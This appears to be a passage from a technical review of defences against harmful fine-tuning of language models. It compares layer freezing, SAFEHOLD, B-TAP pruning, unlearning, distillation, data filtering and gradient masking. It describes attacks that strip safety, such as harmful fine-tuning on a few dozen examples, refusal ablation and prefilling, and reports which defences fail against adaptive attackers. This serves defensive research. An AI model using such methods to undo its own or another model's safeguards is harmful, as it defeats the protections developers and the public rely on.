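Freezing usually does little harm to performance on benign tasks. In Li and Kim's tests, Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca averaged 60.7% accuracy across ten benchmarks, with or without freezing. Llama 3 fine-tuned on Dolly averaged 69.2% without freezing and 69.7% with it. These benchmarks mostly measure abilities the models already had, which freezing should help preserve. They are weaker evidence of how well the models learned from the new data, although the frozen models did reach an equal or lower training loss. Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs to achieve that, so the main drawback was the extra computation.

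The experiments with mixed data measure learning more directly. With 5% harmful data, Llama's average loss on unseen answers from the legitimate task fell from 1.94 to between 1.44 and 1.53 when nothing was frozen, and to between 1.52 and 1.56 with layers 0 to 17 frozen. At the midpoints of these ranges, the frozen model kept nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The control's loss was lower than both, at 1.35 to 1.37. So the lower layers were better to freeze for safety, but also more useful to train for this task.

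Li and Kim also tried the reverse approach, training only the redundant units, which a model seems not to need. They fine-tuned the original Llama-7B base model on Alpaca this way, updating about 20% of its units. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas full fine-tuning lowered it to 8.8%. However, protecting existing abilities limited the gain on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.7%, compared with 37.8% after full fine-tuning.

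*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) proposes RSN-Tune, which separates safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that support general abilities, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to disturb the safety neurons.

### Five checks for a defence

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* ends with five checks for any defence that protects or repairs the part of a model where researchers have located safety. The checks draw on the freezing results and on attempts to repair damaged models after training. In one attempt, removing the two largest directions from the fine-tuning update restored refusal in four models after short training runs, but longer training weakened this effect in Llama.

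1. Test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Layer freezing and the two-direction repair both ended with no refusal in such tests.
2. Report the range over which it works. Freezing in Llama held at five harmful examples and failed at a hundred.
3. Measure refusals of harmless requests too. One repair restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
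4. Compare it with a matched control. One repair projected the update onto directions associated with safety training. Against attackers who had adapted to the two-direction repair, it did no better than shrinking the update by the same amount.
5. Give the developer a way to notice failure. A detector based on the shape of the update caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

These checks are also useful for pruning. B-TAP does fairly well on the fourth check but badly on the third, at least for harmless questions about finance.

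### Preserving refusal without choosing weights

If training can bypass almost any set of frozen weights, a developer might do better to constrain the model's answers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, do this with a method called SAFEHOLD, which leaves every LoRA weight trainable and adds two safety terms to the loss:

L = L_data + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_path

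L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. The other two terms use eight harmful prompts that the company chooses in advance. For each prompt, L_anchor compares the probabilities p that the current model gives to every possible first token with the original model's probabilities q:

L_anchor = average over the prompts of Σ p · log(p / q)

This is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. L_path is the usual loss on a fixed two-sentence refusal, so it trains the model to complete a refusal as well as start one. Each training step minimises all three terms together.

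Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful examples for two epochs. They tested the models on three sets of requests for harmful code, on harmless requests from XSTest, and on HumanEval's programming problems. The table gives averages in percent. Lisa, which Huang and colleagues had compared with Antidote, limited harmful answers best among the five competing defences.

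| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0 | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 95.1 | 59.0 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuned with Lisa | 47.4 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuned with SAFEHOLD | 23.1 | 2.7 | 48.4 |

SAFEHOLD left the models safer than they were before the harmful training. With SAFEHOLD, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 16% of the harmful requests on average. When layers were frozen instead, Llama-Guard rated about 90% of the same model's answers unsafe, even though the model had been trained on only a third as many harmful examples. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain. Tian and colleagues did not include layer freezing among the defences they compared.

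A second pass through the harmful data made SAFEHOLD's models even safer, lowering the success rate from 36.3% to 23.1%. With freezing, by contrast, protection failed as the number of harmful examples grew. The results probably differ because SAFEHOLD trains the model to refuse at every step, so more training on harmful data also means more safety training.

Other results call for caution. The undefended models oddly refused 59% of harmless requests while complying with 95% of harmful ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, by contrast, Llama refused no harmless XSTest prompts after harmful fine-tuning. The success rate also depends heavily on the weight of L_path. For DeepSeek-Coder, it was 35% at the default weight of 1.0, but 70% at 0.5 and 59% at 2.0. The default did best in all five models, which might partly reflect tuning on the same tests. The harmful data also came from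 existing datasets that weren't designed to defeat SAFEHOLD, so the method has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons whose activity had distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the original models. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the activity of 44% to 55% of them. SAFEHOLD raised activity again in 63% to 77% of those affected, although it does not select or protect any neurons. The others did not recover, yet the models still refused most harmful requests. This fits the freezing results. If refusal can survive without some of the neurons associated with it, keeping those neurons unchanged is probably not the only way to preserve it.

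## Whether the capability is removed or suppressed

When a pruned model stops writing harmful answers, pruning may have made it refuse more firmly, impaired its ability to write those answers while leaving the underlying knowledge in place, or erased that knowledge too. The difference matters most once other people can retrain the model, because removing a refusal takes far less training than restoring erased knowledge. The evidence on B-TAP suggests that pruning impairs the writing but leaves most of the knowledge intact, and training on 30 examples is enough to undo much of the impairment.

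### Tests for refusal, impairment and erasure

Refusal ablation is the test for stronger refusal, and it has already shown that this can't be the whole of B-TAP's effect.

To test whether the knowledge survives, researchers can ask the model for the same facts in another form, such as a multiple-choice question, or briefly retrain it on other harmful answers. If a few examples about fraud bring back detailed answers about malware, the malware details must already have been in the weights, because the examples didn't contain them.

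The strongest test of erasure compares the cost of relearning with the cost of learning for the first time. Let C be the amount of training that brings the ability back to its original level, and C₀ the amount that a model without the ability needs to reach the same level. Then

relearning ratio = C / C₀

A ratio near zero means the capability is suppressed, because the behaviour is absent under the tests used but the means of producing it remain and someone can recover them with little effort. If the ratio is near one, the capability has been removed, since restoring the behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Many results will fall in between, and researchers have not agreed on a cut-off.

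Studies often report C without C₀. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time is hard to interpret on its own. If a model recovers after 200 training steps, the information may have still been in its weights, or 200 steps may be enough to teach it to any model. Some defences also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which raises C without removing any information.

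### A recipe the model can explain but not write

Suppose a pruned model can explain why a recipe for a poison is dangerous but produces gibberish when asked to write it. That would not be enough to show that the model still knows the recipe and has only lost the ability to write it.

A model's ability to explain why nerve agents are dangerous is weak evidence that it still knows how to make one. Most people can explain the danger without knowing any step of the process, and the model could be in the same position. Better evidence would come from questions that only someone who knew the recipe could answer, such as which of four ingredients it contains. If the model answers those correctly, it has kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to write it out.

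Whether that loss counts as removal still depends on how much training it takes to reverse. If training on a few other recipes brings this one back, pruning had only suppressed it. If the model needs as much training as one that had never written a recipe, pruning removed the ability to write recipes, even though the facts those recipes draw on remain in the model.

Orgad and colleagues connect their results to the philosophical distinction between knowing how and knowing that. They also cite a 1980 study by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, in which people with amnesia could still learn and retain a skill. The comparison is useful, but a language model's explanation of harm and its harmful answer are both text, so the line between knowledge and skill is less clear than in people.

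### What pruned models still understand

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still label requests as harmful or harmless and explain why a request was harmful. A language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5. All results in the table except the refusal rates come from tests with prefilling.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
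|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refused to label | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 | 4.18 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refused to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely preserved. That is fair for Llama's explanations, which lost 0.4 points and stayed as coherent as before, but more generous for its labels. Pruned Llama caught every harmful request but labelled more harmless ones as harmful, so its overall accuracy fell from 98.5% to 84%. Because the test pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, guessing would score 50%, so Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing.

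Llama's only mistakes were classifying harmless requests as harmful, so it may still distinguish the two kinds of request but have a lower threshold for classifying one as harmful. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" would test this. If harmful requests still nearly always get a higher probability of "yes" than harmless ones, pruning changed the threshold without impairing the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

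By contrast, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model called none of the harmful requests harmless, but it gave neither label to one in ten of them. Some of its lost accuracy therefore reflects trouble answering the question at all.

Qwen's explanations are the weakest support for the claim that understanding survives. Their rating fell by 1.1 points, on a scale with a range of four, after harmful-generation pruning. Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to remove the weights that most support explanations in the same model, which lowered the rating to 3.7. Harmful-generation pruning therefore lowered the rating almost as much as pruning aimed at explanations, though it left the explanations more coherent (0.92 against 0.71).

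Results in the opposite direction are better evidence that writing harmful answers and understanding them are separate. When Orgad and colleagues removed Qwen's explanation weights, its harmfulness score under prefilling rose from 0.17 to 0.51. When they removed its refusal weights with the 2024 method of Wei and colleagues, the rating of its explanations fell to 2.4, yet it wrote harmful answers that averaged 0.64. Its explanations were fluent but wrong. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

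Pruning can also impair labelling without removing the ability to explain. After the researchers removed the weights that support labelling, Qwen called 99% of harmful requests harmless, but its explanations were still rated 4.5. The sets of weights that support all these abilities barely overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033.

None of these tests shows whether the model still encodes the facts that a harmful answer contains. Labelling a request mostly requires recognising its subject, and even base models without safety training carry enough information to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Retraining tests for those facts more directly.

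### Retraining on 30 harmful examples

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on 30 harmful examples, then tested them on HEx-PHI requests. StrongREJECT scores largely recovered, although the researchers call the recovery partial. In the five pairs of answers they print from the retrained Llama models, the unpruned model's answers average 0.73 and the pruned model's 0.66. They chose these pairs to illustrate differences in content, so the averages are only a rough guide to the full results.

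Command A's usefulness ratings, which run from 1 to 10, show a clearer difference. With prefilling, the median for the unpruned models was 9 in all three cases. The pruned models' ratings were lower, and more of their answers scored between 1 and 4. Many of these had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable detail. Others switched to a harmless subject or stopped before giving any specifics.

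The recovery is strong evidence that pruning did not erase most of the knowledge. Thirty examples cannot contain the details needed to answer varied new requests about malware, privacy violations and physical harm, so the usable details the model recovered must already have been in its weights. Orgad and colleagues also conclude that pruning disrupts the mechanism that generates harmful answers without erasing what the model knows.

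The remaining gap in usefulness is harder to interpret. It could come from lasting damage, since both versions had the same training and the pruned ones still gave more empty answers. The pruned weights may have stored some details that no other weights could supply. The small losses on trivia and other benchmarks show that B-TAP damages some knowledge, and it may have damaged harmful knowledge more.

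The pruned models may simply have needed more training. An unpruned chat model only has to stop refusing, and Qi and colleagues got one to do so in six training steps. A pruned model starts with a stronger tendency to refuse and also has to relearn how to write the answer, so it would lag after 30 examples even if it could catch up completely after 300.

The gap between the pruned and unpruned models seems more likely to come from too little training than from lasting damage. A very small dataset restored much of the harmfulness, and Orgad and colleagues do not report that the recovery had levelled off. They could test this by repeating the experiment with 100, 300 and 1,000 examples and plotting usefulness for both models. If the curves met, too little training would explain the gap, but if the pruned model levelled off below the unpruned one, the damage would be lasting. The same judge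 should also rate long answers to harmless requests, in case the pruned model has become worse at all long answers.

Even that experiment would leave C₀ unknown, because it lacks a control model that never learned to write harmful answers. Such a model hardly exists among chat models trained on web text, which includes plenty of harmful material. A smaller experiment could instead use a harmless skill. Researchers could train one model with the skill and another without it, use B-TAP to prune the skill from the first, and compare how much training each then needed to reach the first model's original level. If both needed about the same amount, B-TAP would have removed the skill. Researchers have already made similar comparisons for several ways of deleting knowledge.

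### Recovering facts after unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget particular material. Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of success. Take a question with two equally plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Unlearning has removed the fact if the final weights would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training, in a world where the answer was 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the condition is

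I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

No one can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, but it can undo a general suppression of them. The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the remaining facts divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

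Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried three methods of unlearning:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the text to forget while lowering it on other text.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on the text to forget.
- The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

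For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other tasks through unlearning.

The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and guessing scores 25%. A model that fell from 60% to 53% would have a recovery rate of 88% but would have kept only 80% of its advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Unlearning more aggressively did not prevent recovery. On one set of facts, RMU drove accuracy on other tasks down to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

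Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects hidden facts without false positives. They taught a model some random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, close to guessing.

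Facts that a model learned recently seem easier to remove. When the researchers taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied gradient difference or trained it on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. An unlearning method can therefore look much better on newly taught facts than on knowledge from pretraining, which supplies most of what goes into a harmful answer.

The 30-example experiment resembles this test, since the model trains on some harmful requests and answers others. But Deeb and Roger warn that their method doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practising part of a skill also teaches the rest. Writing harmful answers is partly a skill, so thirty examples could teach a model their usual form from scratch, but not specific facts about subjects the examples don't cover. Usable detail in the model's answers is therefore better evidence of what survived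 pruning than the overall StrongREJECT score.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can often reconstruct a forgotten fact without retraining, by reasoning from related facts. For instance, a model that has forgotten which country a scientist was born in may still be able to name the city and the country that city is in. Wang and colleagues therefore map the facts that a model produces with confidence and make it unlearn selected supporting facts as well. This produced substantially deeper forgetting while preserving performance elsewhere. In a dangerous subject, though, many of the supporting facts will be ordinary chemistry or programming that a developer wants to keep.

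### Two models with the same outputs

A model can behave almost exactly as if it never had some knowledge and still relearn it quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages until the two barely differed. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

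Lee and colleagues next trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as fast as the oracle. The result was similar when the skill to forget was multiplication and division. All three models had nearly the same outputs before retraining, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still held.

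Claims of removal based only on a model's answers have a serious weakness, because a pruned model could score zero on every harmfulness test, including those with refusal ablated, and still have weights that allow rapid recovery. The harmfulness score measures only what the model produces under certain conditions, so recovery has to be measured separately, as the relearning ratio does.

Starting from random weights may also make unlearning harder to reverse. Developers often make smaller, cheaper models by distillation, which trains a new model to copy the outputs of an existing one. If they first make the existing model unlearn something, the new model copies its behaviour but not its weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, and in every case the new model resisted relearning better than the old one. In some cases it was nearly as resistant as a model trained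 without the unwanted data.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed is the list of weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes. As α rises, the old weights shrink and noise replaces them. The researchers then train the damaged model to copy the model it came from. More damage made relearning slower but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

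The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers knowledge related to dangerous biology and hacking. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

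A developer could distil a pruned model in the same way. This might keep much of the leftover knowledge out of the new model, especially if the pruned model produces gibberish wherever it would once have used that knowledge. But the new model would also reproduce the pruned model's faults, including its refusals of harmless financial questions.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

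The most direct way to get a model without certain knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to dangerous biology. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a later, more specialised stage. A milder version sent flagged documents from the later stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

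The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. Filtering held up against this training more than ten times as long as protections added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, the main competing defence, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

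These models are the closest to C₀ at a realistic size. Training on thirty examples restored much of a pruned model's harmful generation, whereas thousands of training steps did not restore a filtered model's biology knowledge. The two experiments measure different abilities, with different models and tests, so their results can't be used to calculate a relearning ratio for B-TAP. They do show that a method can produce low harmfulness scores while falling far short of removing the capability.

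Even against this resistance, retraining takes only modest computation, with one run taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since creating WMDP and its datasets reportedly cost over $200,000. The tested models were weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

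Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the biology that had been filtered out. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A model with a search tool could therefore regain some of the missing knowledge without retraining. Pruning of harmful generation might help, because it interferes with writing the answer wherever the facts come from, but Orgad and colleagues do not report testing this.

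Filtering also seems to work better against harmful knowledge than against willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while toxicity and compliance with harmful requests can arise without any precise knowledge. This fits the pruning results. If a model can learn from almost any text to be helpful and follow instructions, removing examples of harmful help will not stop it from trying to help with a harmful request.

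### Planning the deletion during training

Filtering fails when harmful documents slip past the filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make this less damaging by deciding in advance which weights should hold the unwanted knowledge. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside some attention heads and neurons in every layer. During training, it treats text in three ways:

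- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights, because the method sets the slopes of all the others to zero.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.

When training ends, the developer prunes the reserved weights by setting them to zero, with no need to search for them.

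The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. They then measured how many tokens of biology text it took to return its loss on the subject to that of a model trained on everything. They compared SGTM with RMU and with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The last column divides each result by that of the strict filter, which stands in for a model that never had the knowledge.

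| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Approximate relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filtering biology only | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | 1 |
| SGTM | 92 million | 1 |

By this measure, RMU suppressed the knowledge and SGTM removed it. The strict filter is an imperfect stand-in for C₀, since some biology will have remained in other articles and the filter also removed related subjects that might have helped the model learn. But using the milder filter would barely change the conclusion.

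There are good reasons to expect deletion planned in this way to remove a capability more thoroughly than pruning a finished model does. Ordinary training puts knowledge wherever it reduces the loss, often in weights that also support other abilities. B-TAP has to leave most of those weights alone to protect benign performance, and its scores can miss weights that can stand in for each other. SGTM stops labelled text from changing weights outside the part reserved for deletion. It can also delete a much larger share of the model. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a small bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, or about 3%, whereas B-TAP zeroes at most 0.001% of a model's weights.

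The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates those weights too. In the bilingual experiment, SGTM made the model forget more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Less knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B.

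SGTM requires the developer to choose what to delete before training begins. On Wikipedia, it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In the bilingual experiment, it also did somewhat worse than filtering on the language the model was meant to keep. Someone who already has a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch, whereas B-TAP needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining. The Wikipedia experiment also removed biology as a whole, but a useful model would have to keep most of the subject while losing a small dangerous part.

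It is uncertain whether SGTM could remove harmful generation as B-TAP defines it. Biology and Spanish are fairly easy to recognise in training text, whereas harmful answers cover many subjects and share much of their content with harmless ones. A developer could label answers that comply with harmful requests and direct them to the reserved weights. But if compliance can develop from ordinary helpful text, as the filtering results suggest, the rest of the model could still learn to comply.
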